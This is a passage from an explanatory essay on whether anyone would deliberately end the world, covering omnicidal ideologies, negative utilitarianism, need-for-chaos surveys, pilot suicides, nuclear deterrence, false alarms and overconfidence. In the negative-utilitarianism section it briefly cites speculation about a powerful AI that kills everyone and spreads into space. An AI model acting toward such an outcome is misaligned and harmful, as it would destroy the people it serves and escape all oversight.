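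Some radical environmentalists value a world without humans. For them, premise 2 is true only if "world" means the planet and its other species. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity an "alien species" that must be removed. In 1989, the *Earth First! Journal* published a notice calling for research into a way to eliminate humans while sparing every other species, though its mock-Latin name for humanity makes it hard to tell how serious the writer was.

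The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said that he would press a button without hesitating, at the cost of his own life, if it meant that millions of people would die. Even a hundred million deaths would be little more than 1% of the world's population, so his statement doesn't amount to a wish for extinction, though people often quote it as one. Linkola, who died in 2020, worked as a fisherman for much of his life and never attacked anyone.

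Others who share some of these beliefs have different aims. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children and rejects violence and coercion. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilization but not the human species. James Lee, whom police shot dead after he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010, demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone. That is a reasonable guess, since sterilization would have caused extinction without killing anyone directly, but nobody can check it.

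People who kill others along with themselves may be the despairing exceptions to premise 1. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a "macroscopic version of murder-suicide". Torres's main example is the 1999 attack on Columbine High School, in which two teenagers killed 12 students and a teacher before killing themselves. Torres argues that if the two had hated the whole world as they hated their school, and had a doomsday button, they would plausibly have pushed it to show others "who's boss".

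This motive fits poorly with extinction, because an attacker who wants fame or revenge needs survivors to witness the attack, or at least to suffer the loss. But one of the two did write in his diary about killing mankind, and people in that state may not think about what their motives require. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that an attacker's intended audience might be God, nature or an alien race. Torres considers idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because they are probably the most numerous type.

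*the desire to end the world*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that this desire can be unconscious and could draw a scientist towards a dangerous experiment without the scientist realizing why. The writer recalls hating kindergarten and dreaming that a nuclear war would destroy it. If unconscious motives like this often influenced scientists, it would be hard to tell purpose from accident, but the writer gives no evidence that such feelings affect what scientists do.

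### The benevolent world-exploder

Premise 2 fails most clearly for someone whose only goal is to end suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart described this case in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) to criticize Karl Popper's proposal to aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering, however slight, that the people now alive are certain to experience before they die. So anyone who seriously believes that the only duty is to minimize suffering must conclude that the ruler ought to use it. Smart calls a ruler who would do so the "benevolent world-exploder".

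Smart regarded the act as wicked and took the example as a reason to reject the theory. He anticipated the reply that Popper also held two other principles, one in favour of tolerance and one against tyranny. He thought that both could be justified by long-run effects, such as the misery that tyranny eventually causes, but there would be no such effects to consider if someone blew up the world.

Simon Knutsson (2019) replies that this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being. Under that theory, it would also be right to kill everybody and replace them with happier beings if doing so would make the total even slightly higher than any alternative would.

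In some cases traditional utilitarianism would recommend killing everyone and negative utilitarianism would not. Suppose that the future of the present population would contain 100 units of positive well-being and 40 of suffering, and that a replacement population would have 200 and 80. If these are the only two options, a traditional utilitarian should choose the replacement, because the balance rises from 60 to 120. A negative utilitarian should leave everyone alive, because replacing them would double the suffering. (With a third option of killing everyone and replacing nobody, the negative utilitarian would choose that.)

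Even if Knutsson's comparison of two moral theories is right, negative utilitarianism still conflicts with premise 2. His reply raises another possible exception, because a traditional utilitarian who could replace everyone would need a world but not the people now living in it.

Knutsson also gives practical reasons why someone with either theory might not act. Reducing suffering depends on cooperating with people who want to live. If humans died but other animals survived, more wild animals might live and suffer, with no humans left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. He also argues that a powerful AI that killed everyone might spread into space and create far more sentient beings than it had destroyed.

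Some of these reasons are very speculative, and most of them would disappear if the button destroyed everything permanently. Knutsson rejects the reassuring argument that a sensible utilitarian would develop habits that ruled out killing. He argues that the best habits might vary from person to person, and that a president or dictator might do the most good by being prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

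Torres suggests that negative utilitarians could become a threat if weapons of total destruction became widely available. They would have little use for weaker weapons, which might only add to the suffering. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual outside government that had explicitly adopted the philosophy.

In May 2025 a man with related beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Writings attributed to him objected to bringing people into existence without their consent and looked forward to ending life on Earth. His attack is better evidence than a thought experiment that someone can hold such views and act violently on them. But he attacked one clinic and had no means of ending life on Earth.

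### What surveys can measure

Surveys are a poor way to find out how many people would press the button. The best-known attempt to measure something similar concerns the "need for chaos", which psychologists define as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of about 12,250 people in four countries in late 2018 and early 2019. Respondents rated seven statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree". One statement was "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another described fantasizing about a natural disaster that wiped out most of humanity so that a small group could start again.

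A statistical method for finding groups of people with similar answers produced four profiles:

| Profile | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders, who favour tearing down institutions but not destruction for its own sake | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos, with answers near the middle throughout | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
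| High chaos, with strong agreement throughout | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that between 15% and 19% of people in each country crave chaos to some degree, counting the rebuilders and the high-chaos group. These figures don't measure how many people would destroy the world. The rebuilders slightly disagreed with the disaster fantasy, with an average score of 3.5. The high-chaos group averaged 6.1, but even that fantasy leaves a small group alive, and none of the seven statements describes everybody dying.

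The theory behind the scale also suggests that most of these people wouldn't get what they want by destroying the world. Arceneaux and colleagues think the need for chaos comes from a strong desire for status in people who feel shut out of it and hope to rise by overturning the existing order. They would still need other people to look up to them.

Jokes and careless answers are another problem. In the United States and Britain, people in the medium-chaos group tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously, so Arceneaux and colleagues mostly left that group out of their later analysis. The high-chaos group may also include such people, because all seven statements favour chaos and anyone who clicked "strongly agree" every time, for fun or out of boredom, would end up in it. Researchers later added two statements in favour of order to correct for people who agree with everything.

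Open Forum's *Do 300,000 Kiwis really believe Canada is building an army of mutant super-raccoons?* describes a survey of 810 New Zealanders in which 8.3% admitted answering insincerely. The high-chaos group made up 3% to 10% of people in the four countries. Because the surveys are different, the New Zealand result doesn't show how many of that group were joking, but it shows that a percentage this small needs checking.

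Joke answers are an especially serious problem when a survey tries to measure something as rare as the intent to kill everyone. If one person in a million would press the button, a survey of 5,000 people would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one. If 1% of respondents said yes as a joke, the same survey would include 50 joke answers. Asking more people would not help, because the number of joke answers would grow as fast as the number of sincere ones.

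Careless answers can also make unrelated attitudes look correlated. Most sincere people score near the bottom on both a wish for destruction and a willingness to use violence, while people who answer at random score higher on both. *Careless Responding*, a methodological paper in psychology, warns that failing to remove these respondents often inflates findings or produces spurious ones.

In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) studied 817 German speakers and found that enjoying destruction and wanting chaos in order to rebuild were separate but strongly related. People who scored higher on the scale were also more likely to justify political violence and to say that they would use illegal or violent means for political ends. The study did not track whether people acted on these intentions. Bertrams and Krispenz also treat the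 need for chaos as a state of mind that can change, which fits Ćirković's objection to regarding the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people.

Expecting the end of the world is far more common than trying to cause it. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of research at the University of British Columbia, reports that nearly a third of a national sample of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers also asked whether people feared or welcomed the end, but even believers who welcome it may be content to wait. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider only activist believers dangerous, meaning those who think they must bring about the end themselves.

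Most people seem to want to prevent human extinction. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that participants considered this a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. This supports the claim that premise 2 is true of nearly everyone, but it can't show whether the exceptions are one in a thousand or one in a billion.

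### A button on a website

LessWrong has given its users a real button, though not one that could hurt anybody. Every 26 September they mark Petrov Day, named after Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 2019 the organizers gave 125 users codes that could take down the site's front page for a day, and nobody used them.

The next year they gave codes to 270 users, and one of them entered his, which took down the site's front page. He had believed a message from an account posing as the site's administrators, which said that several people had to enter their codes to keep the site running.

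The man pressed the button because he thought it did something else, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point very well. But the game is weak evidence about real catastrophes. The organizers had chosen users in good standing on the site, and anyone who entered a code risked embarrassment in front of people they knew. The stakes were also low enough that somebody might press the button out of curiosity or as a joke, while someone who wanted to kill everyone would have had no reason to press it.

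### Pilots who crash their own aircraft

Airline pilots provide better evidence because they really can kill everyone on board, and their own lives depend on the aircraft too. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner deliberately crashed it, killing all 33 people on board. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight did the same in the French Alps, killing all 150.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported an average of 504 deaths a year in accidents from 2010 to 2014. The Mozambican crash accounted for about 1% of the five-year total. In 2015 accidents killed 136 people, fewer than the Germanwings co-pilot did. He caused 52% of that year's deaths from accidents and pilot suicide combined, or 29% if the total also includes the 224 people killed by the bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt.

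One bad crash can change these shares a lot, and they also depend on how unsolved cases are classified. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, and investigators have never established why. If a pilot crashed it on purpose, the deliberate share for 2010 to 2014 was about 11%. Still, as in the invented case of the 10,000 people, greater safety raises the share of deaths that are deliberate.

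The world had roughly 300,000 airline pilots at the time, so the two confirmed cases in six years suggest a rate of about one per 900,000 pilots per year. If Torres's 500 people with doomsday buttons pressed them on purpose at the same rate, the first press would come after about 1,800 years on average.

But a pilot who crashes an aircraft mostly kills strangers, while a doomsday button would also destroy his family, his country and anyone who might remember him. Many people who could crash an aircraft might be unable to press the button, so the estimate is probably too high in this respect. It may be too low in another, because airlines screen their pilots and nobody screens the general public.

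### The need for accomplices

After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. A suicidal pilot would then have to persuade or overcome the second person.

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity. But they argue that, with current technology, this would be much harder for one person than for a group of at least several people. In most cases, all the members would need a similar motive. People join violent groups for reasons such as family obligation, romance or excitement, but few would agree to worldwide destruction for those reasons. The group would need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for human extinction.

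Recruiting also increases the risk of being caught. If someone who wants to kill everyone approaches ten possible members, and each independently has a 20% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 89%. The founders of RISE were arrested after recruits informed on them.

The argument is weaker if a leader can use people who don't know the plan. Aum had thousands of followers, but only a small inner circle knew about the subway attack. Such a group needs a few people who want the catastrophe and many who will follow instructions. But anyone skilled enough to do some of the tasks would realize what they were for.

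Technology could also mean that an attacker needs fewer accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman point to tools that let people with less training do work that once needed experts, and they think a "superempowered individual" is conceivable. They still conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term.

They also describe two routes that would take less ability. In the first, which they call an existential spoiler, terrorists sabotage an effort to prevent a catastrophe with another cause, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. A small group could be enough, but only if the threat and the sabotage coincided. In the second, an attack causes so much disruption that governments become unable or unwilling to deal with a separate danger to humanity. The attackers might have had an ordinary political aim and intended to go on living in the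 world, in which case they would have helped to destroy it by accident.

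## States that threaten to press it

Nine governments already have the means to kill on a vast scale, which terrorists would first have to get. These governments' nuclear arsenals come closer to a destruction button than anything else people have built, though nobody is sure that even an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 yearbook estimated that the nine states held about 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia and the United States owned roughly 90% of them, including nearly all of the 2,100 or so on missiles at high alert. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

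Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat only works on an enemy who wants to survive, so a government that relies on it is applying the dependence argument to its enemy and trusting it to act as Yudkowsky expects. But the government also has to persuade the enemy that it would retaliate, even if retaliation would help to wreck the world it needs. When two states deter each other, both are in this position.

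### Intending to retaliate

A plan to retaliate is a conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a certain condition is met. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection. It can't bluff, because its enemy would probably find out through spies or leaks. But it also knows that if the enemy attacked anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

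Kavka argues that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though it would be wrong to carry it out. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does. If it succeeds, the retaliation never happens. The person who forms the intention may have no wish to retaliate.

Kavka's paradoxes are mainly about morality, but self-interest produces a similar one. Suppose a leader counts the loss of his own country as 1 and the loss of the whole world, including his country, as 11. Without a threat, he expects a 20% chance of an attack that destroys only his country, for an expected loss of 0.2. If he commits to a retaliation that would destroy the world, the chance of attack falls to 1% and the expected loss to 0.11, so making the threat is in his interest. Yet if the attack comes, his country is already gone, and retaliating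 would add a loss of 10 and gain him nothing.

In this hypothetical case, someone who values the world highly and calculates correctly raises the chance that the world ends from zero to 1%.

The leader may find that he can't form the intention, however much he would gain by it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) illustrates this with a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, before the drinking is due. Anyone who thinks this through knows they will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, which makes it very hard to intend to at midnight.

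One way out is to become a different kind of person. Kavka suggests that a good leader might have to corrupt himself, for example through re-education that made him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. He distinguishes "deliberately risking killing" from "risking deliberately killing". A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately risks killing, because he accepts that he might kill somebody by accident. A mild young man who joins a violent gang risks deliberately killing, because he accepts that he might become someone who kills on purpose. A state that prepares to retaliate is like the young man. If its threat failed, it would cause the destruction deliberately, even though that destruction was an unwanted risk when the state made its plans.

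Philosophers disagree about whether retaliation would then be irrational. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is rational to carry it out. By 1994 he still defended this principle for promises to cooperate, but no longer for threats. Duncan MacIntosh argues that a consistent theory must treat both forming the intention and acting on it as rational, which is possible only if the person first revises their aims so that retaliating would serve them. On this account, a leader who sincerely threatened to ruin the world would no longer have the goals that made him want to protect it.

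The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Devil's Bargains* that a state might be able to deter an attack without intending to retaliate. An enemy who sees thousands of warheads can't be sure that they won't be used, and that doubt may be enough. Britain partly relies on such doubt. Each prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but rejects the familiar one that it requires a wrongful intention to retaliate if attacked.

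### Removing the choice in advance

A state can also make its threat credible by giving the decision to someone or something else. Kavka mentions people known to be eager for revenge and machines that retaliate automatically.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the second idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, built only to destroy all human life. A computer deep underground would monitor sensors across the United States and set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn called it a "doomsday machine" and used it to challenge the assumption that a more terrible threat is always a better one. By some of the usual standards it would be an excellent deterrent, because it would be frightening and cheap, and an enemy would find it almost impossible to negotiate its way out of the threat. Kahn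 considered it unacceptable because a single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could control it once it was running.

No state is known to have built such a machine. The closest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s and which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear command systems, and from the research of Bruce Blair and David Hoffman. In their accounts, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the leadership failed, a few officers in a protected bunker gained the authority to fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered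 a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Perimeter kept people in the launch process, and it would have fired ordinary missiles at an enemy rather than destroying the Earth. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in a newspaper interview that the system still existed and was on duty, but its present condition is not public. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, and Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange is evidence that the system still has some value as a threat, but not that it works.

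The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if its purpose was to deter, since a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich gave another reason for having it. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, he might feel he had to launch before his command post was destroyed. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter reduced the risk of a mistaken launch by making deliberate retaliation more certain.

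### Two leaders who accepted ruin

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack within three days, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He said Cuba would resist if the Americans only bombed the missile sites, but if they invaded to occupy the country, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. In the John F. Kennedy Library's translation, *Fidel Castro's Letter*, he writes that an invasion would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution. The translation of the copy in the Russian archives, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is milder. In it, he suggests that the moment would be right for "considering" the elimination of the danger.

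Khrushchev took this as a proposal to launch a nuclear attack first. His reply of 30 October, which appears with their other letters in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), called the proposal wrong and pointed out that it would start a world war in which Cuba would burn first. He had the means to launch such an attack, but he clearly stated the dependence argument against it. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to win and "make communism triumph".

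Castro said that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. The Soviet ambassador, Alekseev (1962), reported to Moscow that Castro had meant a strike only if Cuba was attacked, when Soviet soldiers would be dying alongside Cubans. When the letters became public in 1990, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62*, while the Deseret News ran *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S.* Both newspapers reported that his proposal depended on an invasion, which is the natural reading of the letter.

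In another letter, quoted by the blog dwkcommentaries in *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages*, Castro told Khrushchev that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them. Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, asked him about this at a conference in Havana in 1992. McNamara recalls in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that Castro said he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons and had expected Cuba to disappear. McNamara replied, "Pull down the temple on our heads?" Comstock quotes this reply in *Castro's Big Nuclear Secret*, from the documentary *The Fog of War*.

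At the same conference, Castro (1992) said in *Castro Addresses Conference* that he would have refused the missiles if they had been only for Cuba's defence, and that he had accepted them to strengthen the socialist countries as a whole. Someone willing to sacrifice his own country for a wider cause may still need the rest of the world to survive. A global nuclear war would have destroyed the socialist cause too, as Khrushchev told Castro.

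Castro also believed that an invasion would bring nuclear war in any case, so he did not see himself as choosing between war and survival. Premises 1 to 3 give little reason to expect restraint from a leader who thinks the world he needs is already lost. When a journalist asked him about his recommendation in 2010, he said "it wasn't worth it all" (AFP, *Castro regrets moves in 1962 missile crisis*, 2010).

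His condition was nearly met. McNamara writes that on 27 October the American military chiefs recommended an air strike two days later and an invasion a week after that, and that most of Kennedy's civilian advisers agreed. The CIA believed that no warheads had yet reached the island. A Soviet general testified in 1992 that 162 were already there, including some for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading force. In trying to remove a nuclear threat, the Americans might have started a nuclear war because they were wrong about what was in Cuba.

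Adolf Hitler accepted the ruin of his own country for another reason. *Hitler's Order of March 19, 1945* commanded the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies across Germany as the Allies advanced. The order's stated purpose was to deny the enemy anything useful, but German History in Documents and Images, a collection published by the German Historical Institute, concludes that Hitler meant to destroy the German population as punishment for its defeat. He had told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that the future belonged to the "strong people of the East", as the National WWII Museum recounts in *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. If that was his view, he no longer had any goal that needed Germany, so premise 2 was false of him, at least for his own country.

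Speer had opposed the destruction in a memorandum the day before the order. He later secured a role for his ministry in carrying it out, which gave him, army officers and civil servants a chance to obstruct it. They expected to live in Germany after the war and would need its bridges and power stations.

Speer had strong reasons to exaggerate his part in this. At the Nuremberg trials he also said he had planned to kill Hitler with poison gas, according to the transcript at the Harvard Law School Library (1946), and historians have since discredited much of his account of himself. The rapid Allied advance also left little time for demolition. Still, an order to wreck a whole country required a great many people to cooperate over several weeks, and many of them did not want to.

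Subordinates have far less chance to obstruct a nuclear launch. An American president can order one without anyone else's consent, and crews train to carry out a valid order within minutes. An automatic system like Kahn's would not depend on subordinates at all.

### False alarms

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. Both countries have therefore prepared to launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles before the enemy's can destroy them. A leader would have only a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

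Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, since the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, whom LessWrong's Petrov Day commemorates, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had misread sunlight reflecting off clouds.

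Petrov's last reason depended on the Americans being sensible. An enemy who wanted to survive would have tried to destroy the Soviet missiles in a single strike, and five warheads were too few for that. He was applying the dependence argument in an emergency, and he reached the right conclusion.

The decision to launch was not Petrov's, though people often say he saved the world. Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Russian government has an interest in looking careful, and Soviet leaders in 1983 seriously feared a surprise attack.

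On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good at the time, which made an attack hard to believe.

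How likely a warning is to be real depends heavily on the background level of tension. If the system detects every real attack, the odds that an alarm is genuine equal the rate of attacks divided by the rate of false alarms. In a calm period with a one in 1,000 chance of an attack each year and one serious false alarm a year, an alarm is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as true. In a crisis with a one in ten chance of an attack and the same chance of a false alarm, an identical signal would be as likely to be true as false.

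If Yeltsin had launched, he would have done it on purpose, knowing that it would kill millions of people, but he would have wrongly believed that Russia was about to be destroyed whatever he did. For Yudkowsky this would surely count as destruction by mistake. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule it would be an intentional killing by a state. A court would have to consider self-defence and whether he was reckless or negligent in believing the alarm. Terror and error are poor headings for such a war, because it would be a deliberate act based on a false belief.

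### Estimating the risk

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modeled inadvertent war separately from deliberate war. They call a war inadvertent if one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack, and deliberate if one side decides to strike first without such a mistake.

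Their model starts with how often false alarms occur, then estimates how often one would look serious enough to reach the leaders and how often the leaders would respond by launching. One version allows a mistaken launch at any time, and another only during a crisis. The central estimates were around 1% or 2% a year, with uncertainty ranges from a small fraction of 1% to several per cent.

Those ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion. The chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 63% at 1% a year, but about 1% at 0.01% a year. Estimates for the early stages are based on some evidence, including American records of alarms from the late 1970s and early 1980s, but these are old and come from only one of the two countries. The estimate for the last stage has to be based on judgement, since no leader has ever launched a nuclear weapon in response to a false alarm. The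 model also leaves out wars between other nuclear states.

It doesn't estimate the chance of a deliberate war either, so it gives a figure for only one side of Yudkowsky's comparison. Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett (2018) attempted a fuller account. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* sets out 14 ways a war could begin, some intended and some not, and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. It doesn't calculate a total probability. An incident that stopped short of war is difficult to use as evidence, because it might mean that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed.

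### When striking first looks safe

Deterrence depends on the victim of a first strike still being able to strike back. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom describes what could happen if the victim no longer could, a case he calls "safe first strike". The danger in this case comes from ordinary people with strong incentives and does not require an apocalyptic residual.

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not find all at once. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if a nuclear explosion had destroyed other nuclear weapons over a larger area, and if nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first might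 then have survived almost unharmed, while the other side lost everything.

Let *D* be what a country loses if the enemy strikes first, *c* what it loses through retaliation if it strikes first itself, and *s* the chance that the enemy is about to strike. The expected loss from waiting is *sD*, so a leader who cares only about his own country's losses strikes when *s* is greater than *c*/*D*. If the enemy's surviving submarines make *c* 90% of *D*, he waits unless he is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If *c* is only 10% of *D*, he strikes once he is more than 10% sure. Each leader knows the other can make the same calculation, which gives both a further reason for suspicion.

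Neither leader wants destruction for its own sake. Both may be right that they need a world, but each may still attack because he expects to keep his own part of it. That need deters a leader from a nuclear first strike only as long as he expects to suffer for it.

That expectation could also be wrong. Bostrom notes that war planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. A strike that looked safe could have ruined the attacker's own harvests, so a state that set out to destroy its enemy would have accidentally destroyed itself too.

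Some protections against a surprise attack create other dangers. Bostrom mentions that the United States once kept armed bombers in the air at all times, which made retaliation more certain but accidents more likely. Large numbers of missiles in hardened silos can survive an attack, but they may give their owner enough weapons to attempt a first strike.

Missile defence raises a similar problem. In 2025 Trump announced plans for an American shield, Golden Dome, which Russia and China called destabilizing in a joint statement. A shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country had left after losing most of its force. In the notation above, it would lower *c* for the side that struck first. Nobody has shown that such a shield would work, but a rival that feared it might work would have a reason to build more missiles or to launch them sooner.

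## How people with ordinary goals could do it by mistake

A leader who orders a nuclear strike knows roughly what the missiles will do, even if he is wrong about the enemy. Other people could misjudge what their own act will do, or could know that it might end in disaster and take the chance, and Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on such people.

### False confidence

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from experiments on how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge. In a typical experiment, a person gives a low figure they are 99% sure is below the true answer and a high figure they are 99% sure is above it. The range between the two is their 98% confidence interval. If people judged their own ignorance accurately, only about 2% of the true answers would fall outside these intervals.

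The best-known result comes from *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1982 book chapter by the Harvard researchers Alpert and Raiffa. They asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, like "how many eggs does the United States produce in a year?" Yudkowsky reports that 426 of 1,000 true answers fell outside people's 98% confidence intervals, when about 20 should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals were only about a third as wide as they needed to be.

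Changing the wording made little difference. When Alpert and Raiffa asked for bounds that people were 99.9% sure of, the true answer fell outside them 40% of the time, compared with 38% when they asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values. They also gave one group feedback on its first set of answers and a long explanation of the problem, after which its failure rate fell from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%.

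Later researchers have found the same thing so often that they call it "overprecision", and *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes it as pervasive. Critics of the early studies suggested that psychologists might have picked unusually tricky questions. Joshua Klayman and colleagues tested this in 1999 by choosing questions at random. People were only slightly overconfident when they picked one of two answers, but their 90% intervals still missed the correct answer more than half the time.

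The evidence on experts is more mixed. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and independent, all seven would miss only about once in 128 attempts, though they may all have relied on similar methods. In another study, doctors who were on average 88% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right less than 20% of the time. That may be partly caution, since a doctor would rather suspect pneumonia wrongly than miss it.

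Weather forecasters do much better. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints the summary of a 1981 review, which found experienced forecasters quite well calibrated. A forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and learns by the next day whether it rained. Nobody can get that kind of practice at forecasting the effects of technologies that might destroy the world. Training can help a little without such practice. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of people's forecasts about world politics by 6% to 11%.

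Overconfident people can also be too pessimistic. The imaginary expert who put Substance P's threshold at around 4,000 terawatts might be wrong because the true figure is 200,000. So the experiments are a reason to distrust anyone who claims to be nearly certain that something is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous.

Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert puts the odds against something at a million to one, without good statistics or a well-tested model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. He adds that this isn't an exact conversion, and it can't be a general rule. If experts had dismissed 14 unrelated doomsday fears this way, the rule would imply about even odds that at least one was justified. The estimate makes more sense for dangers that somebody has a specific reason to suspect.

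A mistake may go unreported even when many colleagues could notice it. Yudkowsky cites a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped under the door of a room. People who were alone in the room reported it 75% of the time. When three people were together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If the three had acted independently, the figure would have been 98%. Each person apparently saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong. So a larger group with access to a dangerous technology has more people who might set it off, and may still be worse at raising the alarm.

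### One optimist among many

Honest errors can lead to disaster when any one person can act alone, even if nobody is overconfident on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this with a simple model.

Suppose that each of *N* people could start a project alone, and would do so only if they thought it would benefit everyone. The project's true value is *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. If *V* is negative, a person wrongly goes ahead when their error is greater than −*V*. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. Then one person goes ahead with probability

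*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and at least one of the *N* people goes ahead with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

This is the same formula as for people with destruction buttons, except that *p* now comes from a sincere misjudgement instead of a slip or a murderous impulse. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| True value of the project | One person | Five people | Ten people | A hundred people |
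|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
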